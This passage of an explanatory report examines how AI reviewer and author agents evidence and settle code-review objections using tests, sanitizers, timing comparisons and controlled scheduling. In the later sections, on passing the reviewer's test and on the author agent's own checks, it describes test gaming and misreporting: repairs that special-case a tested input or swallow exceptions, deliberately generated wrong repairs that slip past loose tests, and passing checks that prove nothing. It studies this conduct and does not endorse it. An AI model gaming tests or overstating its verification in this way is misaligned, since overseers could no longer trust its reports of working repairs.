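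It is unclear how many of the 192 structural tests are this narrow. Two of the researchers independently judged whether 50 of the benchmark's tests captured the original comments, and agreed on 84% of them. They attributed the rest to tests that covered only part of a comment and, occasionally, tests that were too closely tied to one implementation.

### Why no input makes the code fail

Many review comments ask for changes that leave the program's behaviour exactly the same. These comments cannot be turned into a behavioural test, because such a test can distinguish two versions of a program only if some input makes them behave differently.

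*Concerns identified in code review* (Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe, 2022) classifies 417 concerns from reviews in seven open-source Java projects, including several that cannot be turned into a test. One reviewer, commenting on design, was "pretty sure this class doesn't belong here at all" because it seemed to be meant for testing. Moving the class to another package would leave its methods unchanged, so a test that calls them cannot reveal that the class is in the wrong place. The harm comes later, perhaps when another developer mistakes the class for part of the product and builds on it.

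Zhang and colleagues give an example of a maintainability comment from PyTorch Lightning, a library for training neural networks. The code used a constant, `IS_COLAB`, to check whether it was running in Google's Colab notebook service. The reviewer asked for `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead, to match the existing code. If a project makes the same check in two ways, somebody may later update one and forget the other. Until then, the inconsistency need not cause any failure.

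Comments about documentation are less straightforward. One of the Java reviewers noticed that a timeout was in milliseconds although the documentation suggested seconds. A reviewer agent could treat the documentation as correct and write a test that sets the timeout to 5 and expects the program to wait up to five seconds. The test would fail because the program would give up after five milliseconds. But if the documentation is wrong, the right fix is to correct it, which wouldn't make the test pass. An author agent that instead changed the code to pass the test would make every existing timeout a thousand times longer.

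Another reviewer called a variable name "meaningless" and could not tell what the variable held without looking further. Renaming a local variable everywhere it appears doesn't change what the program does, so its name can mislead only a person or an agent reading the code.

### What human reviewers mostly find

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), the standard study of this question, Mäntylä and Lassenius examined nine reviews at a software company and 23 by students. They call a defect *functional* if it may make the system fail when the code runs. An *evolvability* defect makes the code more error-prone, less compliant with standards, or harder to understand and change. Testing can't detect evolvability defects, which other researchers usually call maintainability problems.

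Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues counted more than 1,400 code changes that developers made during review (*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, 2014). *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) summarises experience at Microsoft.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Maintainability | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | Findings, without false positives | 77% | 23% |
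| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | Findings, without false positives | 85% | 15% |
| Beller and colleagues | Changes made during review | 69–81% | 19–31% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | Review comments | At least 50% | About 15% (possible defects) |

Developers act on review comments that cannot be turned into tests. Among the changes that Beller and colleagues counted, the largest categories were edits to code comments (20%) and to identifiers, the names of things in the code (10%). Developers discarded 7% to 35% of review comments, depending on the sample.

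If a reviewer agent's comments had the same mix as those at Microsoft, only about 15 in 100 would be candidates for a behavioural test. If the agent could write a valid test for 60% of those, as in the earlier invented example, a strict rule would accept nine comments and discard 91. An agent's mix may well differ. The studies also don't show that reviewers overlook bugs in favour of style, because developers in the 2009 study had already tested their code and presumably fixed some functional defects before review.

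The percentages also don't show how much each kind of comment matters. One functional defect can do more damage than dozens of bad names. But poor structure also measurably slows later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment that compared two systems with the same functions but different structures. Adding a feature to the poorly structured system took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer.

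### Checking a convention without running the code

A program can often check such a concern by inspecting the source text. Gunawardena and colleagues judged that software could detect 38% of their 417 concerns with no false alarms or misses. Existing tools could detect 22%, including spaces left at the ends of lines, the most common type. The other 16% would need new but simple checks.

The remaining 62% (260 concerns) needed a person, including all 31 about design. Another 57 were about logic and functionality, and a reviewer agent could still have demonstrated some of those with a behavioural test.

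Even similar review comments can differ in whether they can be turned into a test. A tool can easily find a method that has no documentation. But one reviewer complained that some documentation had "just enough here to pass checkstyle", a tool that looks for such omissions. Identifying what that documentation lacks requires understanding the code.

Written project rules are easier to check with a program. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-CC, a benchmark that checks whether coding agents follow the contribution rules of 12 Python projects. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 rules from the projects' documentation. After the researchers excluded duplicates, subjective rules and rules the benchmark could not observe, 989 remained, of which 823 were mandatory. Claude then wrote a small program to check each mandatory rule. Some rules concern the names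 of test files or the documentation of public functions, and others require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Only 294 of the 823 programs check their rule exactly, such as a limit on the length of a commit summary (the one-line description of a saved set of changes). The other 529 approximate. For example, Django's rule calls for summaries in the past tense, so the program checks whether the opening verb ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms. It agreed with a human reader on 99.6% of 3,661 summaries, but wrongly rejected "Doc'd", short for "documented".

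Other programs approximate their rules more crudely. When a change to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, marks a function as deprecated, the project requires an entry in its reference list. The program checks that the author edited the list, but not that they added the right name. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the 823 programs, and their verdicts suggest that about 87% of the full set apply their rule correctly.

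A rule is subjective when nobody has written down what counts as a violation. Dang and colleagues say a program can't check a rule if stating its failure condition requires a word like "reasonably" or "appropriate". A reviewer agent could apply the same criterion to its own objections before trying to turn them into tests.

A check can show that a patch breaks a written rule without showing that anything is wrong with what the code does. In one run, an agent's patch for Django passed the whole test suite but contained `assertTrue(all(...))`, where Django's guidelines require `assertIs` with the value `True`. The guideline makes sense because `assertTrue` also accepts values such as 1 or a non-empty list. But Python's `all` returns only `True` or `False`, so the two assertions would behave identically here.

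Such rules are also specific to each project. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one. Only 12 of the 823 rules closely resemble a rule in another project.

A structural test is not evidence of a defect if it would reject code that behaves correctly. It can still show that a change breaks a convention, if the project adopted that convention before the review. If the reviewer agent invented both the requirement and the test, a failure shows only that the author agent chose a different solution.

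If any failing test satisfies the executable-evidence rule, a reviewer agent can turn any preference into an accepted objection by writing a test that fails unless the source contains the text the agent would have written. The rule should therefore require a test that runs the code under review. Separate checks that apply to every change should enforce written conventions.

Those separate checks would have many violations to catch. Dang and colleagues tested coding agents across four models and two agent frameworks, and the agents broke 43.1% of the applicable rules when they had to look the rules up themselves. Giving the agents the rules in a file raised compliance by almost nine percentage points, and they solved about as many issues as before.

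### Would the rule push reviewers towards edge cases?

Review agents already comment on edge cases more than people do. Zhang and colleagues sorted comments from people and from four review tools into ten categories. The tools commented more often on testing and on robustness, which covers unusual inputs and other edge cases, but much less often on design, documentation and maintainability. This is probably because those three depend on habits that a project has developed over years and may never have written down.

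The benchmark's main experiment suggests the same pattern. Each tool reviewed 184 pull requests, a coding agent revised the code in response, and the researchers ran the revised code against the tests derived from the human comments.

| Tool | Comments per pull request | Behavioural tests passed | Structural tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% |
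| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% |

All four tools did better on the behavioural tests, although 38.1% is only 16 of the 42. Narrow structural tests like the `TextField` one may explain part of the difference. Together, the tools' reviews led to passes on 97 of the 234 tests (41.5%). Human reviewers score 100% because the benchmark kept only comments that had led the coding agent to pass the test.

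A low score therefore doesn't mean that a tool's comments are bad. Two annotators read 92 of them, on six pull requests, and judged 77 (84%) useful because they raised a valid issue or suggested an improvement. The sample is small, and the annotators were not the projects' own developers, who may find fewer comments useful, as CodeRabbit's high rejection rate suggests. We also don't know how many of the 77 could have come with a failing test, and a strict rule would discard those that couldn't.

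Even if reviewer agents kept raising the same objections, strictly requiring a failing test would make edge cases a larger share of the accepted ones. Suppose an agent raises 20 objections: eight about robustness to edge cases, three about wrong results in ordinary use, four about missing tests, and five about design or documentation. It writes failing tests for six of the robustness objections and one of the objections about wrong results. Robustness then accounts for six of the seven accepted objections, or 86%, compared with 40% of those raised. None of the objections about missing tests is accepted, because a test of code that already works will pass.

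No published experiment shows whether reviewer agents would also change what they look for, but it seems likely if their instructions or training reward accepted objections. An empty list or a missing value is easy to try, while finding a wrong result in ordinary use requires knowing more about what the program is for. Some of the resulting failures would involve inputs the code never receives, like the empty list that crashes the averaging function in the earlier example. The author agent would then add a check for a situation that can't arise, leaving more code to maintain.

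A rule that requires tests only for claims about behaviour would reduce this pressure, since a good objection about design could still count without a test. But a reviewer agent that can't demonstrate a suspected bug would then have a reason to present it as a complaint about readability.

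## Can security, performance and timing faults be shown by running the code?

Running the code can demonstrate most security, performance and timing faults, but an ordinary test often passes even when the fault is present. Code can return the expected value and still write past the end of its memory, show a page to the wrong person, take ten times as long as before, or fail once in 5,000 runs. A reviewer agent needs other kinds of evidence for these faults, and the neutral runner has to accept that evidence.

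### Memory errors

Suppose a change to a C program copies a customer's name into a 16-byte buffer without checking its length. A 17-byte name overwrites a byte that belongs to something else. If the program never uses that byte, the function still returns the right result, and a test that checks the result passes.

The error can be exposed with a *sanitizer*, a compiler option that adds checks to the program. These checks stop the run when the program accesses memory outside the proper area, and print the line responsible. The reviewer agent submits the 17-byte name and a command that builds and runs the program with the sanitizer on. It doesn't have to supply an expected value, because the implicit oracle covers memory errors.

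Reaching the faulty line is the hard part, since a sanitizer checks only the code that runs. The test should submit the long name through a form or a file, as in real use, because an earlier step may reject names that long.

Fuzzing suits memory errors because a crash or a sanitizer report shows when the fuzzer has found one. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Over six months, a fuzzer found 37 and a system built on a language model found 45. Only about 25% of the bugs were the same, though separate experiments suggested that the overlap could be nearer 60%. On either estimate, each tool found many bugs that the other missed, so a reviewer agent that suspects a memory error should try a fuzzer as well as its own inputs.

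### Logic flaws

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties that every program should have, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A missing permission check breaks a program-specific rule, and the program keeps running normally.

Suppose a change adds a page where customers can read their invoices, but the code never checks whose invoice it is showing. Once the reviewer agent has noticed this, the test is short:

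```
def test_other_customers_cannot_read_invoice():
    reply = get_invoice(owner="Ana", signed_in_as="Ben")
    assert "Ana's address" not in reply.text
```

The assertion checks for the leaked address rather than a particular error code, because some sites return "forbidden" and others respond as if the invoice doesn't exist, and either would be a correct fix.

Knowing the access rule is harder than writing the test. Ana and Ben might work for the same company, which lets its staff see each other's invoices. Most projects never write down who may see what, so the reviewer agent has to infer the rule, perhaps from the checks on similar pages, and cite those checks as the source of its expectation.

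Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests how well language models find faults of this kind. The benchmark holds 21 real bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. Nine come from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code without the repair and tried four methods:

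- **Agentic code review.** The agent reads the code, forms suspicions and tries them out.
- **Informal correctness proofs.** The model argues in ordinary prose that the code always obeys a rule, and any step it can't justify points to a possible bug.
- **Fuzzing with a model's help.** The model writes checks for a fuzzer to run.
- **Symbolic execution led by a model.** A tool treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down each path.

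The model had to work out which rule the code should obey in one set of trials, and the researchers gave it the rule in the other.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The model was reading the source code when it found the 13 bugs credited to symbolic execution. The symbolic engine confirmed only two of them.

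Anthropic's researchers attribute the simple methods' success to the models' skill at reading code. A model can infer what the code is meant to do, guess where it might fail, and test the guess. A fuzzer doesn't infer the code's purpose, so it needs a check that recognises a wrong result, and it still has to generate an input that produces one. Even with the check supplied, it did so for only one of the 21 bugs.

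**Agentic code review found nearly twice as many bugs when it was given the rule that a change must preserve.** This suggests that teams would help their reviewer agents by writing down such rules, for example "only the owner may read an invoice". The gain might differ for permission checks, because the benchmark covers a database, an image library and compression tools rather than websites with user accounts.

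The results measure detection, and the scoring was lenient. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and had three runs per bug. The researchers counted a bug as found if any input gave different results on the faulty and repaired versions. The model could therefore submit up to 2,999 inputs that revealed nothing and still get credit for the bug, whereas a reviewer agent that raised thousands of objections to get one right would be useless. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the models also found 316 other bugs in old versions of these projects. Of those, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is passing the remaining 127 to the developers. Neither result gives a false-positive rate, which would also require a count of the claims that turned out to be wrong.

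The grading also relied on a repaired version of the code to show which result was right, without anyone having to state the rule. Reviewer agents don't have a repaired version. Their nearest substitute is the parent version, which helps only if the change broke a rule that the old code followed.

Newer models do better. Using agentic code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of the improvement may come from memory, since Antipov notes that the newer models recall some of these old bugs. Memory can't explain the previously unknown flaws that Claude found in current software, including more than a hundred errors, one of them present since 2020, in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before letting them run.

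### Slowdowns

To show that a change makes code too slow, a reviewer agent has to choose a threshold, a workload and a number of runs, because no running time is wrong in itself. An author agent can dispute each choice.

A limit in seconds is the simplest threshold but a poor one. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the calendar software cal.com by the agent Devin, which reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Devin's test required the calculation to finish within 2 seconds, and a maintainer suggested 1 second. If the tested calculation really takes about 70 milliseconds, a later change could make it 14 times slower and still pass even the 1-second limit. The same test could also fail on an overloaded machine when the code hasn't changed.

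A reviewer agent would do better to compare the changed version with its parent on the same machine and object only if the difference exceeds, say, 5%. A threshold of zero would lead to too many objections. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Java library RxJava in which 67% of code changes made something significantly slower.

The workload matters because a bad algorithm can be fast on small inputs. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,538 pairs of programs 30 times each. A benchmark had listed one program in each pair as faster, but only 6% of these were measurably faster on the benchmark's own tests. The researchers examined 308 of the other pairs by hand. In 99, the "faster" program contained no meaningful improvement. In the remaining 209 it did, but the tests were too easy to reveal it. Agents then wrote more demanding tests,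 which showed a difference in about a quarter of the pairs where the original tests had shown none.

A demanding workload can also be an unfair test. *Finding Performance Issues in Database Systems by Exploiting Dormant Code Paths* (2026) points out that a crash matters on any workload, but developers will generally accept a slowdown on a rare workload to speed up a common one. The reviewer agent should therefore say who would run its workload, just as it cites a source for an expected value. Standard benchmark suites are less open to dispute, but they miss many performance bugs. For JIT compilers, which translate programs into machine code as the programs run, the suites detect only about a quarter of these bugs, according to *Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs* (2026).

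Repetition matters because the same code takes a different time on every run. In this invented example, the runner alternates between the versions for ten rounds and also runs the parent version a second time in each round. Times are in milliseconds:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 119 | 101 | 99 | 102 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 103 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
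| Changed | 112 | 113 | 111 | 114 | 112 | 110 | 113 | 112 | 111 | 112 | 112 |
| Parent again | 101 | 100 | 98 | 101 | 103 | 99 | 100 | 102 | 101 | 101 | 101 |

Over ten rounds, the changed version's median time is 12% higher than the parent's, and it is slower than the first parent run in nine rounds. If the two versions were equally fast, the chance of at least nine such rounds would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. The two parent medians differ by only 1%, so the machine's own noise can't explain a difference of 12%. The changed version was 6% faster in the first round only because the parent happened to run slowly, perhaps because another program was using the processor.

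That 1% applies to a workload chosen in advance. If the reviewer agent tries 50 workloads on code that is no slower, the chance that at least one looks this bad is about 40%. The runner should therefore repeat the measurement after the agent has chosen a workload, and ignore the timings that led to the choice.

No benchmark appears to score agents on proving that a proposed change makes code slower. *Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studied changes that coding agents made to speed up Python software. A separate agent, which couldn't see what the change's author had claimed, tried to write a workload for each change. For the first 150 changes, it produced a usable workload for 91 (61%), at about 37 cents each. It failed on 14 because they only added new code, so the parent version had nothing to compare against, and on 13 because they needed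 an outside service.

Sehgal and colleagues measured the versions much as in the table, with ten alternating rounds and a second set of parent runs. They called a change faster only if its median time fell by at least 5% and its slowest run was faster than the parent version's fastest. **Of the 82 changes they analysed, 32 were faster, 28 showed no clear difference and 22 were slower.** So an agent can produce the evidence for an objection even when it isn't looking for a slowdown. The sample is small and preliminary, and up to 15 of the changes come from one project.

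Requiring every run to agree guards against false alarms but can also hide a real slowdown. In the invented example, the one parent run that took 119 milliseconds is slower than every run of the changed version, so this requirement would reject a valid objection.

A slowdown can depend heavily on the workload, as in the largest one Sehgal and colleagues describe. A change made a photo program use ready-made thumbnails, and the agent's workload put 500 unrelated files in the thumbnail folder. The program took 10.2 seconds instead of 0.9. An author agent could reasonably question whether anyone keeps such files there.

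The researchers also recorded the program's system calls and found that calls to list a folder had risen from 294 to 12,294. Such counts vary far less than timings, but a higher count doesn't always mean a slower program. After another change, the same program made 3.5 times as many system calls and finished 12% sooner.

Counts are most convincing when they grow with the input. A common mistake is to fetch a list from a database with one query and then send another query for each item. A test can load the page with 10 items and with 100, and compare the number of queries. Sound code might send two queries each time, while the faulty code sends 11 and 101. Any repair that stops the growth will pass, whereas a test that demands an exact number of calls can reject a sound repair. Reviewers need this help because the five language models tested in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) caught almost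 none of these mistakes by reading the code.

Some bad performance changes are easier to challenge with an ordinary test. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 agent-written changes that were intended to speed up code and that maintainers had already merged. Nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower, and 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests didn't cover. If the new behaviour is wrong, the reviewer agent can show this without measuring speed.

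People still check automatic performance alerts where performance matters most. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) describes how specialists at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, inspect each alert, discard the false ones, and file a bug only after confirming which change caused the regression. A failed timing test from a reviewer agent probably deserves similar caution.

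### Faults that depend on timing

Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns or run side by side. In a race condition, the result depends on the order in which the threads' steps happen. Suppose two threads sell concert tickets and one ticket is left. If both check the stock before either records a sale, they both sell that ticket, but if the first thread finishes before the second one checks, the program works correctly.

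*REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes a real timing fault in the Firefox browser. One thread removed the last item from a shared list and was about to record that the list was empty. If another thread added an item before that happened, the record was wrong, and the program later skipped a safety check and crashed. The fault could occur only during a single statement, and only when the list was about to become empty, so ordinary runs would almost never trigger it.

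By the same reasoning as for random inputs, a test that fails with probability *p* on each run will fail at least once in *n* independent runs with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A fault that appears once in 5,000 runs has a 0.06% chance of appearing in three runs and an 18% chance in 1,000 runs. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 15,000 runs.

The check against random failures makes this worse. If the runner executes the test three times and requires the changed version to fail every time, a correct objection about this fault is accepted about once in 125 billion attempts. Dropping the requirement would let flaky tests through.

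A runner could instead compare how often each version fails. Suppose both versions run equally often, and the test fails five times on the changed version and never on the parent. If the two were equally prone to failure, the chance of all five failures falling on the changed version would be 1/32, or about 3%. For a fault that appears once in 5,000 runs, collecting five failures takes about 25,000 runs per version. That is feasible if the test lasts a tenth of a second, but not if it lasts a minute. The method also requires a parent version without the fault.

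*Controlled scheduling* makes reproducing a timing fault depend much less on luck. A tool chooses which thread runs next at each access to shared data. When a run fails, the tool records its choices and can repeat them, so a failure that appeared once in thousands of runs can appear every time. The reviewer agent would submit the recorded schedule with the test, and the runner could then keep its strict requirement.

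The remaining difficulty is finding the schedule, because even a small program's events can happen in an enormous number of orders. Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang built REINS, a tool in which an agent suggests the order in which a few events must happen for the suspected bug to appear. The scheduler enforces that order and leaves the order of all other events to chance. On RaceBench, the largest of three benchmarks, REINS found 38 more bugs than the best competing tool in the same time. It also found six previously unknown bugs in two real projects, and the developers have confirmed three of them.

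REINS is also useful when an attempt is unsuccessful because, unlike an ordinary passing test, it records whether the planned order occurred. If it didn't, the agent needs a better plan. If it did and nothing failed, the suspicion may be wrong.

REINS checks only for crashes, hangs and failed assertions, so it would miss the oversold concert unless someone added an assertion that the stock never drops below zero. A recorded schedule may also stop working once the author agent repairs the code. If the repair adds a lock that makes the second thread wait, the harmful order becomes impossible and the tool can't replay it. The runner would have to count the failed replay as a pass, but only after checking that the order is impossible and that the edit hasn't merely moved the places where the tool switches threads.

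A *race detector* monitors a running program and reports when two threads use the same memory, at least one of them changes it, and nothing, such as a lock, keeps them in order. This provides evidence of a timing fault even if the harmful timing never occurs, as long as both threads reach the code in question.

A report from a race detector is weaker evidence than one from a memory sanitizer. Hellerstein counts the absence of data races among the universal properties, but according to *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026), most data races are harmless and need no repair. Many timing bugs also involve no data race. In the Firefox case, the fault was a gap between two steps that were each safe on their own. A lock protected the list, and the program read and wrote the record with operations designed for use by several threads, so a race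 detector would probably have reported nothing.

A timing fault can also be a security flaw. Claude found a macOS flaw that let any local user gain full control of the computer, and according to Antipov, Apple attributed it to a race condition. A reviewer agent that suspects such a flaw may need to control the order in which operations run to trigger it, and cite a permission rule to show why the result is wrong.

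### Suitable evidence by type of fault

| Fault | Suitable evidence | Typical reason for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | An input that triggers a sanitizer report | No input reaches the faulty line |
| Missing permission check | A request by the wrong user that succeeds, with a source for the rule | The rule is unwritten and the reviewer agent doesn't infer it |
| Other logic flaw | An input whose result breaks a stated rule | The reviewer agent doesn't know the rule, or nothing recognises the wrong result |
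| Slowdown | Repeated, alternating timings of both versions on a realistic workload | The workload is too small, or noise hides the difference |
| Work that grows too fast | Counts of queries or other operations at two input sizes | The test data has only a few items |
| Data race | A race detector's report, with an explanation of the harm | The test never runs both of the conflicting accesses |
| Other timing fault | A recorded schedule that reproduces the failure | The harmful order is rare, or the program returns a wrong result without failing |

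## Does passing the reviewer's test settle the objection?

Passing the reviewer's test does not settle the objection. It shows only that the revised code satisfies the test's assertion for one input. The same bug may still affect other inputs or other parts of the program.

In the keyboard example, the admitted test gives the function `[1]` and expects False. An author agent could satisfy it like this:

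```
def check_keyboard_type(keyboard):
    if isinstance(keyboard[0], int):
        return False
    ...  # the rest is unchanged
```

The test now passes because the first row is an integer. But `[None]` still crashes on the same line as before, and `[]` crashes in the new check. The author agent addressed only the number 1, but the underlying problem is that the function never checks whether each row is a sequence.

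A repair can also fix only one of several places where a bug causes failures. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. The compiler packed function arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later, when a routine tried to read them. An agent added a check to that routine, which stopped the reported crash. Other routines still read the badly packed arguments, so similar array operations kept crashing. The developers had repaired the compiler instead.

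The assertion may also check only part of the output. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, which changed the meaning of some formulas by leaving out the brackets around denominators when it printed them. One test required only that the output differ from the known wrong text. A repair that rearranged the formula before printing passed this test, although it left the faulty part of the printer unchanged. The same repair failed a test that required the exact correct text.

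Reviewers sometimes write weak assertions deliberately so that a test accepts several good repairs, but such a test usually accepts some bad ones too. The earlier test, for example, requires only that the function return without an exception for an empty keyboard, so an author agent could pass it by catching every exception and returning True.

### How many wrong repairs get through?

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* measures this on 1,104 tests that four tools had written for SWT-Bench. Every test had the fail-to-pass property, so by the usual standard they were all valid. For each issue, GPT-5-mini wrote 280 altered versions of the developers' repair, with instructions to pass the tests but leave the bug. It wrote 56 versions in each of five ways:

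- a free attempt with no particular strategy
- hiding the symptom, for example by silencing a warning
- repairing only some of the affected code
- adding a special case for the tested input
- swapping in a similar operation, such as `>=` for `>`

The researchers ran each version on the generated test and the developers' own test. If a version passed the generated test but failed the developers' test, the generated test had let a wrong repair through. The median test let through 20% of the versions. About 71% of the tests let through at least 5%, and 24% let through at least half. GPT-5-mini could see both tests and was trying to get past them, so an ordinary author agent presumably produces such repairs less often.

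The researchers also gave the tests to a repair agent, to see whether they helped:

| Test given to the repair agent | Correct repairs without the test | Correct repairs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (lets through less than 20%) | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Loose (lets through 20% or more) | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Wrong (rejects the developers' repair) | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Loose tests gave no benefit on average. But the agent already had a written bug report, so a loose test could still help an author agent that didn't know about the bug.

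In another experiment, one agent wrote both the test and the repair for 433 issues, and 166 of the repairs were wrong. In 80 of those cases, the test was valid but the wrong repair passed it, so the agent stopped. In the other 86, the test was wrong too, which is nearly twice as many as expected if the mistakes were independent. Using separate author and reviewer agents may reduce these shared mistakes. It helps less with the 80 cases where a wrong repair passed a valid test, because a separate reviewer can also write a test that is too loose.

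### Tightening the test

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* proposes a remedy called CoHarden, a loop in which an agent writes a test before attempting any repair, then produces a repair and a revised test together. A language model makes up to 12 wrong variants of the repair, and the loop runs them on both the revised test and the previous one. If more than 20% of the variants pass the revised test but fail the previous one, the loop goes back to the original test and gives the agent a list of the variants that passed the revised test. The loop can run for up to five rounds.

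With GPT-5-mini, the loop raised the share of correct repairs from 61.4% to 69.4% and the cost per issue from 56 to 84 cents. Most of the gain came in the second round. Five rounds of general advice to review and improve the work raised the share to only 63.8%, so extra effort alone doesn't explain the improvement. With Claude Opus 4.5, the loop raised the share from 70.8% to 78.7%.

The loop compares each test only with an earlier one, so it can't detect a wrong repair that both tests accept. Tightening also made some tests wrong. The share of tests with the fail-to-pass property fell from 83.3% to 78.9% over the rounds, presumably because some had become too specific to accept the developers' repair. A reviewer agent that keeps adding demands could easily make its tests too specific as well.

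### What the author agent's own checks prove

Author agents often run their own checks and report that they pass. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded 3,730 such checks by repair agents and reran each one on the buggy code, on the agent's version at that moment, and on the developers' repair. **Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% gave no evidence that the bug was gone**, because they would have passed on the buggy code too.

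Xu and Wu give the example of a date formatter that handles regional settings wrongly. The agent edits it and then checks that the output is a string, which was already true before the edit. When agents received no feedback about their checks, 23.8% of runs ended with a submitted repair supported only by this kind of evidence.

Telling agents that a passing check also passed on the buggy code helped a little. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it cut the share of submissions backed by such checks by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to reconsider the evidence, but did not detectably increase the number of successful repairs. With a second model, it had no detectable effect beyond that of the reminder.

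A reviewer's admitted test doesn't have this weakness, because it failed when the runner ran it on the unrepaired code. The project's existing tests often have it. Tests that passed while the bug was present can show that the repair broke nothing they cover, but not that it removed the bug.

### Attacking the repair again

People also write repairs that stop only the reported case. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and it could write a file named `../escape.txt` outside the folder chosen for unpacking. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path starts with the folder's path. This stopped the reported attack, but an archive could still write into a neighbouring folder whose name began with the chosen folder's name. For example, `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` starts with `/tmp/x/target`. The developers fixed this in 2025 by adding a separator to the end of the folder's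 path before comparing.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, use this case to motivate a system that treats every repair as a new target:

1. One agent turns the description of a vulnerability into a working attack.
2. A second agent repairs the program until it blocks that attack.
3. The first agent looks for a different attack on the same weakness in the repaired program.
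4. If the new attack works, it becomes a permanent requirement, and the second agent revises the repair.

A neutral runner decides whether each attack worked. An inconclusive run counts for neither side, so an agent gains nothing by breaking the build. The final repair must block every attack in the collection and pass the project's regression checks.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and up to four rounds of new attacks. **In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a repair that had already blocked the first attack.** Some of these may be variations on the same attack, because only replays of an earlier command were rejected. Later repairs were no safer, and the agent got past four of the eight that faced a fourth round.

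The researchers then scored the final repairs on attacks that people had written separately and that neither agent had seen:

| | One repair attempt, no attacks | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, among attacks that the official repair stops | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Blocked, among attacks that the official repair misses | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Average cost per vulnerability | $0.45 | $2.09 |

More of the gain came from the repeated attacks than from giving the repair agent a working attack at the start. The benefit also came from a minority of cases, since the two methods tied for 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities on attacks that the official repair stops.

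Iranmanesh and colleagues caution that the loop stopping means only that the attacking agent found no more attacks or that the budget ran out. Four runs used all four rounds and were still finding new attacks. Even among the attacks that the official repairs stop, P2Patch fails to block about 15% on average, partly because it produced no accepted repair for three vulnerabilities.

### Did AI security patches succeed 26% or 86% of the time?

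The difference between blocking an attack and repairing a flaw also explains much of a 2026 dispute. The password-manager company 1Password had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 patch six recently disclosed vulnerabilities that all needed complicated repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet define success as closing every known attack path without wrongly changing what the program does. The two models graded the patches, and the researchers excluded attempts in which an agent appeared to have looked for the official repair.

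1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080 patches:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Closed the vulnerability and did no other harm | 26.0% |
| Closed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The security company Trail of Bits published a rebuttal in September. Its main finding, according to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, was that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. Trail of Bits also objected that some prompts contained instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings instead of the highest.

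The 86% figure measures whether a patch stops one known attack. The 26% figure measures whether it closes every known attack path and leaves the rest of the program behaving properly, so the same patch can pass the first measure and fail the second. According to Wheeler, Trail of Bits itself considers 86% far too generous as a measure of full repair.

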